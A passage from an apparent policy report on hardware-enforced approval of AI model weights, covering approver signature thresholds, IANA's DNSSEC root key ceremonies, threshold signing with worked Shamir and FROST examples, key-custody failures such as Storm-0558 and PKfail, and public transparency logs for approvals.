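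It would also be hard to find neutral approvers that have enough expertise and do not depend on any of the blocs for chips, trade or defence. The third bloc would probably insist on a veto over changes to the list of approvers, since the other two could otherwise replace a neutral member with an ally.

Licences to operate chips may need a much lower threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running, so all of them would have to agree before it could be switched off. This 1-of-n rule suits licences because the aim there is to prevent political shutdowns. It would be dangerous for model approvals, as the 23% figure for 1 of 5 shows.

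### Whether withdrawal should need fewer signatures

An authority may need to withdraw approval quickly if researchers discover that a model can do serious harm, which is a reason to require fewer signatures for withdrawal than for approval. If five approvers are each unavailable 10% of the time, there is a 0.86% chance that fewer than three can sign and a 0.05% chance that fewer than two can.

However, if withdrawing a model takes only a few signatures, a minority can overturn its approval. Suppose approval takes three of five signatures and withdrawal takes two. Two approvers who oppose a model cannot stop the other three from approving it, but they can withdraw it afterwards. The model therefore needs four approvers willing to let it run. In general, if there are n approvers and withdrawal takes w signatures, a model stays approved only while at least n − w + 1 approvers are unwilling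 to withdraw it.

Setting w at n − k + 1 avoids this contradiction, because withdrawing a model then takes as many approvers as blocking it would have. With a 3-of-5 rule, both take three. With unanimity, both take one, so a single hostile government could shut down models that people already relied on.

A temporary suspension could allow a fast response without giving a small group as much power. For example, two of five approvers could suspend a model for two weeks, and the suspension would lapse unless a third confirmed it. Thieves would have about a 2.3% chance each year of getting two keys, but they could cause only a short interruption. The same two approvers should not be able to suspend the same weights repeatedly. A chip could enforce this by recording past suspensions, although it could not check whether the approvers had found new evidence. Hospitals and other essential services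 might need an exemption from even a short suspension.

If approvals expire and renewal takes as many signatures as the original approval, n − k + 1 approvers can also end a model's approval by not signing the renewal. One remedy, suggested by Aarne and Petrie's extension rule, is to require fewer signatures for renewal than for approval. Two of five approvers might be enough to keep an existing model running. A chip that receives both a renewal and a valid withdrawal should follow the withdrawal, so that two reckless approvers can't keep a dangerous model running.

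*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) uses separate thresholds for approving and rejecting changes in systems that involve AI agents. A proposal fails if rejections reach a set limit or if any evaluator with a veto objects. It passes if neither happens and enough evaluators approve. Otherwise, it goes to further review. Suppose a proposal needs three approvals from five evaluators, and two rejections are enough to stop it. It would fail with three approvals and two rejections, but would go to further review with two approvals, one rejection and two missing votes.

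A chip could not safely apply this rule on its own. An operator who wanted to run a model would submit the three approvals and leave out the two rejections, and a chip without a network connection could not detect the omission. The authority would therefore have to count the rejections before it released an approval, for example by letting its signing device combine the votes only after a fixed voting period had ended.

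## Protecting and splitting the signing keys

A k-of-n rule depends on each approver keeping control of its own key. The best-documented example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, computers have been able to detect altered DNS answers by checking a chain of signatures that starts with this single key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, guards the key through its IANA service.

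The DNS resembles weight signing because machines worldwide hold the public half of its root key, while a separate organisation uses a lesser key for daily work. Any lesson for model weights is still an inference, because the DNS root key signs only short lists of other keys, about four times a year, and nobody has to judge whether those lists are dangerous.

### Two sites, four safes and 21 volunteers

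IANA keeps copies of the key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has one safe for its hardware security modules (HSMs) and another for the smartcards that activate them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides control among the following people.

| Role | Number | What they control | Minimum at a signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site | The script, and a guard key that every deposit box needs | 1 |
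| Internal witness | At least 2 per site | Entry to the secure rooms, together with the administrator | 2 |
| Equipment safe controller | 2 per site | The combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 |
| Credentials safe controller | 2 per site | The combination of the safe with the smartcards | 1 |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | 3 |
| System administrator | At least 2 per site | Repairs to equipment | 1 |
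| Recovery share holder | 7 in total | Part of the key that decrypts the backups | 0 |

The 14 officers and seven key-share holders are volunteers from the technical community. They cannot work for ICANN or for Verisign, the US company that maintains the top-level DNS file.

A signing takes at least nine people, but getting at the key takes only seven: one administrator, one witness, two safe controllers and three officers. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding a corrupt group of this kind at less than one in a million if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The claim holds for one site with two people in each of the four staff roles. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², and the chance that at least three of seven officers are is about 0.0038, so the result is

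(1 − 0.95²)⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in 3 million. This assumes that people become corrupt independently. If one employer could order the administrator, witness and controllers to cooperate, only the officers would stand in the way, and the chance of finding three dishonest ones would be about 0.4%.

### Creating the key and keeping it offline

IANA creates each root key at a planned ceremony. Staff activate an HSM, which generates the key internally. They announce the key's fingerprint, a hash that identifies it, to the witnesses and export the public half. They then make encrypted backups of the private half for both sites and restore one onto each of the building's other HSMs.

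Nobody may use the new key until its backups are in the safes at both sites. Trusted staff carry the backup packages and should not travel together. If they lose track of a package on the way, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to treat the key as compromised and never use it. Discarding a key at this stage does little harm because no one depends on it yet. A weight-signing authority should finish the same steps before a chip maker builds the public key into a chip, since a permanent root key could not be replaced.

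The signing equipment stays off the network, and staff move data in and out on portable media. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for signing the rules that limit what an AI system can do. Its signing terminals would stay offline and switched off except during signing, with the private keys on USB devices. The paper assumes the keys stay secret and does not analyze attacks on hardware, so its security argument still needs a custody procedure like IANA's.

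### Delegating the daily work

The DNS root key certifies a working key held by Verisign, which uses it to sign DNS data every day. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), a month or two before each ceremony Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter. The signing system checks that Verisign holds the matching private keys and that the request follows on from the previous one. Staff also confirm the file's hash with Verisign over a separate channel, such as the telephone, so that an attacker who intercepts the file cannot substitute a different key.

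IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a list of keys for each. Each signature is valid for no more than 21 days, so a thief who stole only the working key could use it for weeks rather than years. A thief who also took Verisign's signed lists for the rest of the quarter could keep using the key until the last list's signature expired. To make a combined theft harder, ICANN bars anyone who helps guard the root key from also guarding Verisign's key.

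A weight-signing root key could certify issuing keys for a quarter at a time in the same way. But if a chip rejects an issuing key after its certificate expires, it will also reject the approvals signed with that key. The authority could re-sign its current approvals every quarter. With 300 approvals, the signing would take little effort, but operators would have to deliver the new files to every chip that has no network connection.

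### Choosing an HSM

IANA's old HSMs prevented export of the private key to another manufacturer's device. This made the key harder to steal but tied it to one supplier. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) reported that the supplier was leaving the business and would offer no successor to the device. IANA had chosen the device partly because it was the only viable one with the highest US security certification.

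IANA could not move the key, so it had to create a new one on a different type of device, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) scheduled the key change for October 2026, after a long publicity campaign. IANA had also generated a key on the old devices in 2023 but decided to destroy it unused.

AI chips with a permanent root key could not adapt to such a change. Their designers could include a second root key from the start and keep its private half in another manufacturer's HSM. Making the key exportable would avoid the problem but would give thieves another way to copy it.

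The new devices have a lower certification than the old ones. ICANN believes the main difference is that they lack active tamper monitoring, which erases the key if somebody opens the case, even when the device is switched off. The monitoring needs constant power, and its battery can fail. ICANN decided it could do without the monitoring because it would respond to a break-in the same way with either device. A weight-signing authority that could not replace its root key would have more reason to choose the stronger protection.

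Verisign used the same discontinued product and also switched to Thales, according to Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (2025). The root key and the working key therefore depend on one manufacturer again, and a flaw in its devices could expose both.

### Activating the key for one task

At a signing ceremony, the administrator and witness open the safe room, the controllers open the safes, and at least three officers unlock their deposit boxes. The officers' smartcards go into the hardware security module (HSM) one at a time. If the HSM asks for a PIN, it is 11223344 for every card. IANA publishes this PIN, so the protection comes from physical control of the cards.

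Enough officers must remain present while the HSM is active. The root key may sign only a list of DNS keys or a proof that IANA still holds it. Afterwards, staff deactivate the HSM, seal everything in numbered, tamper-evident bags, and return the bags to the safes. DigiNotar, by contrast, left some of its keys active all the time.

IANA publishes a detailed record of each ceremony. *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the record for 12 November 2026, includes the script with notes made on the day, footage from three cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also includes the computer's operating system and its hash, so outsiders can examine the software. The record has four signing logs because IANA signed alternatives for continuing, delaying or reversing the planned key change.

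The agenda allowed four and a half hours for nine people, or about 40 person-hours. A weight-signing authority that held a similar ceremony every week would need about 2,100 person-hours a year, roughly one full-time employee. Travel would be a bigger obstacle, since IANA's officers come from all over the world and normally attend only once or twice a year. The authority could reserve full ceremonies for its root key and have local officers activate the issuing keys.

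Independent officers and published camera footage mainly make it hard for the people who control the building to hide a break-in, but cannot physically stop one. IANA's procedure allows staff to force open a deposit box when an officer loses the key, and a corrupt group could do the same without permission.

### Backing up and destroying the key

Each site stores two encrypted backups in its equipment safe. IANA has split the key that decrypts them among the seven recovery share holders, and any five can reconstruct it. The holders keep their shares in places such as bank deposit boxes and must prove every year that they still have them. An attacker would therefore need both a backup from a safe and five of the shares to read the backup.

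If three share holders lost their shares, the other four could not decrypt the backups. IANA could issue new shares as long as it had a working HSM, so the yearly check gives it a chance to replace lost shares before a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) treats a lost key and a compromised key as separate emergencies. IANA can still sign with a compromised key, but someone else may be able to use it too.

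IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks officers and key-share holders to be ready to reach a site within about 48 to 72 hours in an emergency. They must keep a valid passport and, if they need one, a US visa. Because both sites are in the United States, the US government could block a recovery by refusing them entry. An international weight-signing authority would need sites in more than one country, preferably in rival blocs.

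When a new root key replaces an old one, IANA keeps the old one for 30 days, then destroys it at each site's next ceremony. Staff delete it from every HSM and destroy the backups, and IANA's policy forbids archiving a copy. In 2026, IANA also destroyed two HSMs at each site, and its records of *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) include the certificates of destruction. Destroying old keys would be even more important for model weights, because chips that cannot update their root key would accept approvals signed with a forgotten copy until the chips stopped working.

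### A broken lock and a pandemic

In February 2020, IANA was replacing the locks on its safes in El Segundo when one of the old locks failed. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced on 12 February that that day's ceremony could not go ahead. A locksmith had to drill through the safe, which took two days instead of the expected few hours. Davies's *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) reported on the morning of 15 February that work was still going on, and the ceremony took place that evening.

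*Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), written by one of the officers, describes the delay. Most participants had planned to stay for only two days, but three officers could wait, which was the minimum required. DNS users noticed nothing, because IANA signs the lists for each quarter at least 33 days before the quarter starts. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, checks of DNS signatures would start to fail in July. IANA had considered using the officers' smartcards in their absence, either by getting their deposit box keys in advance or drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of independent officers.

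IANA went ahead with a version of the plan. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four officers sent their keys to staff, who would act for them at a ceremony with as few people as possible. IANA also planned to sign nine months of lists at once, enough until the end of March 2021. The plan protected the DNS from an outage. But Myasoedov's concern was reasonable, because the organisation's own staff would control every part of the process for a day.

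A weight-signing authority would face the same choice if its approvals expired every few months. It could reduce the pressure by signing renewals well in advance or by appointing officers who live near each site. IANA completed all four of its ceremonies in 2026, so the procedure can be reliable under normal conditions.

### Three ways to share control

Each of IANA's HSMs holds the whole root key and uses it only after three officers have presented their smartcards. The key is not split among the cards, so a flaw in the HSM could let someone use it without any cards.

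In 2008, the US government consulted on how to sign the DNS root. In one option it considered, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, several organisations share the job of root key operator, and each holds a fragment of the key. Approvers of model weights could likewise each hold a fragment of one key, or each could have a separate key.

| | Separate signatures | Shamir's secret sharing | Threshold signature |
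|---|---|---|---|
| What each party holds | Its own complete key | A share of one key | A share of one key |
| Where the shared key exists in full | There is no shared key | In one machine during each signing | Nowhere, if the parties create it jointly |
| What the chip checks | k signatures against a list of keys | One signature | One signature |
| Evidence of who signed | In the approval | Only in private records | Only in private records |
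| Replacing a party | The chip needs a new list | New shares, same public key | New shares, same public key |
| Quantum-resistant version in 2026 | Available | Available | Mostly research |

When each approver signs separately, any outsider can see who approved a model. If two approvals set different conditions for the same weights, the signatures show who signed both. A threshold signature looks the same whichever members took part, so an approver could deny having signed a dangerous model. This would be a serious drawback for governments that don't trust each other.

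### Shamir's scheme by hand

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published his secret-sharing scheme in 1979. When two signers are required, the scheme hides the secret in a straight line, which takes at least two points to draw.

Suppose the secret is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The person sharing the secret picks a random slope, here 3, and computes points on the line

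f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The three shares are

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

To recover the secret, the holders of shares 1 and 3 first find the slope, (5 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −5/2. Modulo 11, −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6/2 = 3. They then subtract the slope from f(1) to get the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

They can also multiply share 1 by 7 and share 3 by 5 and add the results:

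7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7.

These multipliers depend only on which holders take part. Anyone can work them out without knowing the secret.

Someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The holder of share 1 knows that f(1) = 10, but a secret of 4 would fit with a slope of 6, and a secret of 9 would fit with a slope of 1. Every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits. For a k-of-n rule, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems replace the prime 11 with a prime that has dozens of digits.

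To sign with Shamir's scheme, the holders have to bring their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the whole key. Malware on that machine, or a dishonest operator, could copy the key during the few seconds it is there. The thief could then sign without the shares, and the holders might not find out. The scheme is therefore better for backups, which an authority hopes never to use, than for regular signing. IANA uses secret sharing only for the key that decrypts its backups.

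### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signing avoids this exposure because the holders combine pieces of a signature instead of pieces of the key. The best-known scheme for signatures like Ed25519 is FROST, described in RFC 9591, a 2024 document from the internet's cryptography research group.

The main part of such a signature is a number

z = r + c × s,

where s is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c comes from hashing the message together with some public values. Suppose c is 4, and holders 1 and 3 choose the random numbers 4 and 2. Each uses the multiplier from the previous example on their own share:

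- Holder 1 computes 4 + 4 × (7 × 10) = 284, which leaves 9.
- Holder 3 computes 2 + 4 × (5 × 5) = 102, which leaves 3.

The pieces add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Someone with the whole key would have computed (4 + 2) + 4 × 7 = 34, which also leaves a remainder of 1. The signature is the same, but neither holder revealed a share, and no machine held the whole key.

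FROST takes two rounds. In the first, each holder picks two random numbers and sends out values that commit them to those choices. In the second, each holder sees the message and everyone's commitments, and returns a piece of the signature. A coordinator then adds the pieces together. Each holder ties their two numbers to the message and the group of signers, which stops a dishonest member from mixing pieces from different sessions.

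The holders must never reuse their random numbers, because doing so could reveal their shares. One holder can also spoil a signature by sending a false piece, although the coordinator can identify that holder and try again with others. RFC 9591 doesn't specify how the holders should create the key jointly. It includes a simpler method in which a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, but the dealer's machine then briefly has the whole key.

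An ordinary Ed25519 checker can verify FROST's Ed25519 signatures, so a chip would not need new circuitry. Each approver must still check the hash of the weights on a separate machine before returning their piece of the signature.

Sharing a key also makes gradual theft harder, because the holders can replace their shares without changing the key. In the example, they could add the line 4x, which is 0 at x = 0, to the original line. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6. Holders 1 and 3 still recover 7 from them, but a thief who combined the old share 1 with the new share 3 would get

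7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which leaves 1.

A thief who steals three separate keys in different months can use them together unless chips have stopped accepting the earlier ones. If the holders instead have shares of a single key and refresh them regularly, the thief must steal three shares between two refreshes. Under a 3-of-5 rule with a 5% yearly risk of theft for each holder, refreshing every quarter would cut the yearly risk of a false approval from 0.12% to about 0.008%, if the thief loses access to each machine before the next refresh. All holders must delete their old shares, because any three from the same period can still sign.

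For an authority made up of rival governments, the best choice would probably be for each government to sign separately, using threshold signing internally. The chip would require three valid signatures out of five, and outsiders would know which governments had signed. Each government could split its own key among several offices and refresh the shares without asking the other governments.

### Threshold signing and quantum computers in 2026

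The US standards agency NIST was still gathering designs for threshold cryptography in 2026. The March 2025 second draft of its call for submissions covered threshold versions of existing NIST algorithms as well as newer schemes. NIST wanted to study the submissions before deciding what to recommend, so an authority that needed an official standard would have to wait.

FROST would not withstand a large quantum computer, because its signatures rely on elliptic curves. Threshold versions of ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant algorithms, are harder to build. An ML-DSA signer normally has to discard several attempts before producing a signature that does not leak information about the key, and a group has to do this together without its members revealing their shares.

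Threshold Raccoon, a scheme published in 2024, lets up to 1,024 signers share a key and produces signatures of about 13 kilobytes. But these are not ML-DSA signatures, so a chip would need separate circuitry to check them. Other designs let small groups produce ordinary ML-DSA signatures, but they are too new to rely on for a key that chips might have to trust for a decade.

SLH-DSA would otherwise suit a root key well, but it is even harder to split. The signers would have to compute a very large number of hashes jointly without any of them seeing the secret inputs, which would be slow. Separate signatures avoid these difficulties because each approver can sign without a special protocol. They are also small enough to store together, since three SLH-DSA-128s signatures take up only 23,568 bytes.

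### Storm-0558 and the key Microsoft forgot to retire

In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that US officials link to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group had accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

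Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after the process caused a major outage. Two years later, the old key still worked. Because of a separate flaw in how Microsoft's systems checked tokens, it also gave access to company and government accounts.

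The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert set up by the department's own staff showed unusual access to its email. Microsoft later suggested that the key had leaked through a file saved when a system crashed, but it never found a file that contained the key. When the Board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how the thieves had got the key.

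A weight-signing authority could make the same mistakes even with excellent HSMs. To avoid them, it should practise replacing issuing keys until the process is routine, so that nobody has a reason to postpone it. Each issuing key's certificate should also state which approvals it may sign, and chips must enforce that limit. Otherwise, someone who steals a key for approving minor fine-tuned versions could use it to approve a frontier model.

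### Test keys in finished products

Poor custody of keys can also begin at the factory. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed that PC makers had shipped products with test versions of the platform key, the top key in Secure Boot, a problem it called PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI had provided these keys as samples, with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and expected manufacturers to replace them.

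Binarly found affected firmware released between 2012 and 2024 and listed nearly 900 affected device models. The private half of one test key had appeared in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password. Anyone with that private key and administrator access to an affected PC could change the list of permitted software and bypass Secure Boot.

A chip maker could mistakenly leave a test key for approving weights in its production chips. Before the chips ship, inspectors should read out the root public key and compare its fingerprint with the one announced when the authority created the key. Checking even one chip in 1,000 would easily catch a test key left in a whole production run. The authority should also use a separate format for test approvals and make production chips reject it.

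### Private keys inside the chips

A chip needs only public keys to check approvals, but remote attestation requires a private key inside the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from deployed processors, and someone with such a key could sign false reports about what a chip is running.

Each chip should have its own attestation key, so that a stolen key can forge reports from only one chip. Petrie and Aarne would choose the physical protection based on its purpose. If inspectors only need to verify how chips were used, an enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough, since an owner could not open many chips without being noticed. If chips must keep enforcing a rule after their owner has openly abandoned it, each enclosure should permanently disable its chip before anyone can extract the keys.

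## Publishing every approval so that false ones show

A stolen signing key is most useful while nobody knows about the theft. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft found out only because a customer noticed strange access to its own email. Certificate Transparency tackles this problem on the web by listing website certificates in public logs, where outsiders can look for certificates that should not exist.

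Google engineers set out the design in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), an experimental standard also known as RFC 6962. The DigiNotar break-in was a large part of the motive, because investigators there could not rely on logs that the intruder had been able to alter. Applying the design to model weights is this report's inference.

### From submission to the browser's check

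A certificate usually goes through the following steps.

1. The certificate authority (CA) drafts the certificate and adds a marker that makes browsers reject the draft. It signs the draft and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the draft leads back to a root certificate it recognises, which keeps out spam. It then returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, commonly 24 hours.
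3. The CA puts these promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. Each log adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the root, along with the time and the number of entries.
5. The browser checks the promises when it visits the website. If there are too few, it refuses the certificate.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download every new entry and look for certificates that the owner of a website did not order.

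Under the standard, signing a false draft is as serious as issuing a false certificate, so a CA can't excuse a false entry by calling it a draft.

Browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates gives CAs a reason to use the logs. A thief with a CA's key can still sign a certificate in secret, but browsers that enforce the rule will reject it until the thief submits it to the logs. Logging gives the domain's owner a chance to notice the false certificate, but it does not verify that a certificate is genuine.

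When someone visits a site, the browser normally checks the log's promise to add the entry, not proof that the entry is there. A dishonest log operator could issue the promise and never add the entry. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that Chrome originally required one of the promises to come from a Google log, partly because few other logs existed. In March 2021, Chrome began auditing whether logs kept their promises. O'Brien's *Chrome CT Policy Update* (2022) then replaced the Google requirement with one for promises from at least two log operators, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy still includes this rule.

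The delay before an entry appears has also shrunk. Chrome began accepting a newer type of log in 2025. One engineer pointed out in the discussion under DeBlasio's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that these logs return the entry's position together with the promise, leaving little reason for a delay. At first, Chrome also required a promise from an older type of log, in case the new software failed in several places at once (DeBlasio, 2025, *removal of one-6962-log requirement*).

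### Proving an entry with three hashes

A log uses the same kind of Merkle tree as the one for checking weights in pieces. Suppose it has eight entries, with hashes h1 to h8. The operator combines these in pairs:

- h12, h34, h56 and h78 each cover two entries
- h1234 and h5678 each cover four
- the root covers all eight.

The operator proves that entry 3 is in the log by supplying the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone with entry 3 and the signed root can check the proof.

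1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

If they match, entry 3 is in the tree. The three hashes take 96 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more hash. A log of one year's approvals, at the 30,300 imagined earlier, would need 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines h1234 with h56, which should give the old root. It then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, which should give the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed any of the first six entries, no set of hashes would pass both checks. The monitor doesn't need to download the old entries again.

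### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian CA called Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. This is the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, which millions of devices use to look up websites. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare counts twelve such certificates issued between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes of issue, but the other seven lasted much longer.

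| Valid from | Revoked | Days in between |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 |
| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 |
| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 |

Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also said that the certificates' private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

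All twelve certificates were in public logs, but nobody raised a public alarm until a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice because it runs logs and sells a monitoring service, but its monitoring did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so Cloudflare had not switched it on for all its domains.

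Cloudflare mishandled warnings sent to its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, and responded only after Zhang (2025) posted *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020* to a public mailing list on 3 September. Three of the certificates were still valid that day. Once Cloudflare had declared an incident, Microsoft began blocking the certificates within about nine hours and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning, so the response took far less time than detection.

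Even this late discovery depended on luck, because Fina could have issued the certificates without logging them. Most DNS software does not require certificates to be in a log, so they would still have worked for any such software that trusted Fina. Microsoft's systems trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, and Apple's and Android's systems did not.

Browser makers have since tightened some rules, but gaps remain. According to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a certificate seller's blog post, Chrome required CAs to log every website certificate from 15 June 2026, whether or not a browser would check it. Such a rule would not have bound Fina, because Chrome didn't trust Fina's certificates. DeBlasio's *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (2026) also notes that Chrome enforces logging only for root certificates that it includes by default. A company that installs its own root on its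 computers can therefore issue certificates without logging them.

### Requiring a log entry for every approval

A weight-signing scheme could make logging a condition of approval. After its usual checks on the weights and the approval, the chip would verify proof that the approval was in the log. A thief with an issuing key would have to publish a false approval before any chip would accept it.

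The chip should require an inclusion proof instead of a promise. Browsers accept promises because websites don't want to wait for new certificates, but an authority that has spent weeks testing a model can wait a few hours for its log entry.

Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party never signed something is much harder than proving that it did. Mandatory logging also helps with this problem, because inspectors only have to read the log to find every approval that chips could accept. However, someone could sign a false approval in secret and log it months later, so the absence of false approvals in the log today does not show that the key is safe.

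Developers who sign models through Sigstore already leave entries in its public log. These entries usually contain a file's hash and signature rather than the file itself. Developers can search the log for signatures made in their name. But almost anyone can add an entry, so the log is not a list of approved models.

**Who would notice a false approval.** The approvers would have to watch the log themselves, because a false approval, unlike a false website certificate, has no website owner to recognise it. If five governments sign separately, each can search the log for its own signature and compare the results with its record of the models it agreed to approve. A regulator could also publish its decisions in a second log, so that outsiders could look for approvals without a matching decision.

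Staff could check each entry by hand at 300 approvals a year, but at 83 a day they would need software to compare the lists and raise an alarm only when an entry had no match. Otherwise they would soon get too many alerts, as Cloudflare did. The authority should also test its monitors by adding harmless false entries without warning and timing the response.

An operator could load falsely approved weights as soon as the proof was available, so an alarm raised by a monitor even an hour later could come too late. To allow time to react, the chip could require a second signature, which independent parties would issue only after the entry had been public for three days. Any approver could object during that time. Security fixes would also have to wait, so the authority might need a faster route for them that required more signatures.

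Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that a certificate authority could certify a second authority whose certificates never appear in the first one's log. A thief with the root key could likewise create a new issuing key. The chip should therefore require a log entry for the issuing key's certificate as well as for each approval. It should also require one for each firmware update, because altered firmware could remove the log check.

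A standard proposed by Benjamin and colleagues, still a draft in July 2026, would make it impossible to issue an unlogged certificate. The certificate authority (CA) adds an entry to its own log and signs the state of the log, instead of signing each certificate and then submitting it to a log. The certificate consists of the entry, its inclusion proof, and signatures from the CA and other parties. This design would suit an authority that signed each day's approvals together.

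### Logs with two histories

A dishonest log operator could help a thief by keeping two versions of the log. Chips would receive proofs from a version containing the false approval, while monitors would see one without it. Every inclusion proof would be correct for the version it came from.

If anyone obtains signed roots from both versions and the operator cannot show that one version extends the other, the roots prove that the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted all of a log's users to exchange the roots they had seen, which they called gossip, but their standard left the method for later. Gossip would be especially hard for AI chips in a closed data centre, whose owner may be the one trying to hide the false approval.

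Independent witnesses offer a more practical defence. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof, so an honest witness can follow only one history. The chip accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are five witnesses and the chip requires three signatures. As with contradictory approvals, one corrupt witness who signed both histories could be enough to get both accepted. But monitors could discover this by comparing the latest roots from all five, as Benjamin and colleagues recommend. The operator would need three corrupt witnesses to hide the secret version from that comparison. Rival governments would make good witnesses for this reason, and each could insist that the chip always require its signature, though this would also give each a veto over new models.

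A witness checks only that new entries were added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones, and may never see the entries' contents. The operator could add a false approval and then refuse to show it, perhaps claiming a technical fault. Monitors would know that an entry was missing but not what it contained. Benjamin and colleagues describe a stronger alternative called a mirror, which keeps a full copy of the log and signs only what it has copied.

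Mirroring a log of model approvals would take little storage, unlike mirroring the web's enormous logs. If each approval and its signatures took up 30 kilobytes, 30,300 approvals a year would add less than a gigabyte. An authority would therefore have little reason to accept witnesses that did not keep copies.

Honest mistakes can break a log too. An operator who restores an old backup may sign a root that conflicts with a later one, and witnesses will then refuse to continue. When this happens, Benjamin and colleagues let a CA start a new numbered log. They also advise limiting which log numbers browsers accept, since a CA could otherwise hide an entry in a log that nobody was checking, such as log 500. Chip designers would have to choose a similar limit before manufacture or provide a secure way to raise it.

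### Chips without a network connection

An isolated chip can still check that an approval is in the log. The operator delivers the approval, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures in one file, and the chip needs only the witnesses' public keys. This also protects the operator's privacy, because the chip never has to query the log about a particular model.

Petrie and Aarne similarly say that licences can reach a chip by any channel. For operators who need frequent deliveries, they suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. It could bring new log roots into a secure data centre without giving anyone a way to send the weights out.

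Regular deliveries to chips would also shorten the proofs. Benjamin and colleagues propose sending browsers selected log roots in advance, so that certificates already in the log by then need an inclusion proof but no signatures. A chip could receive such a root with its monthly licence and check the witnesses' signatures on it once. A model approved after the latest delivery would still need the longer proof that includes signatures.

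An isolated chip cannot check whether it has been given the same log as everyone else, but it could store the last root it accepted and require a consistency proof for each new one. If an operator loaded a false approval from a secret version of the log, the chip would reject every later root from the public version. An inspector could also get a signed report of the stored root from the chip and check whether the public log ever had that root. The check would reveal the deception only when the inspector visited, and only if the owner had not hidden the chip.

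### Models whose existence is secret

Some developers will not want to announce a model months before its release, and armed forces may never want to. The authority could publish only a hash of each approval, which still allows some monitoring. In Benjamin and colleagues' design, log entries contain hashes of websites' public keys instead of the keys themselves, and an owner who sees an unfamiliar hash under their own name knows that something is wrong.

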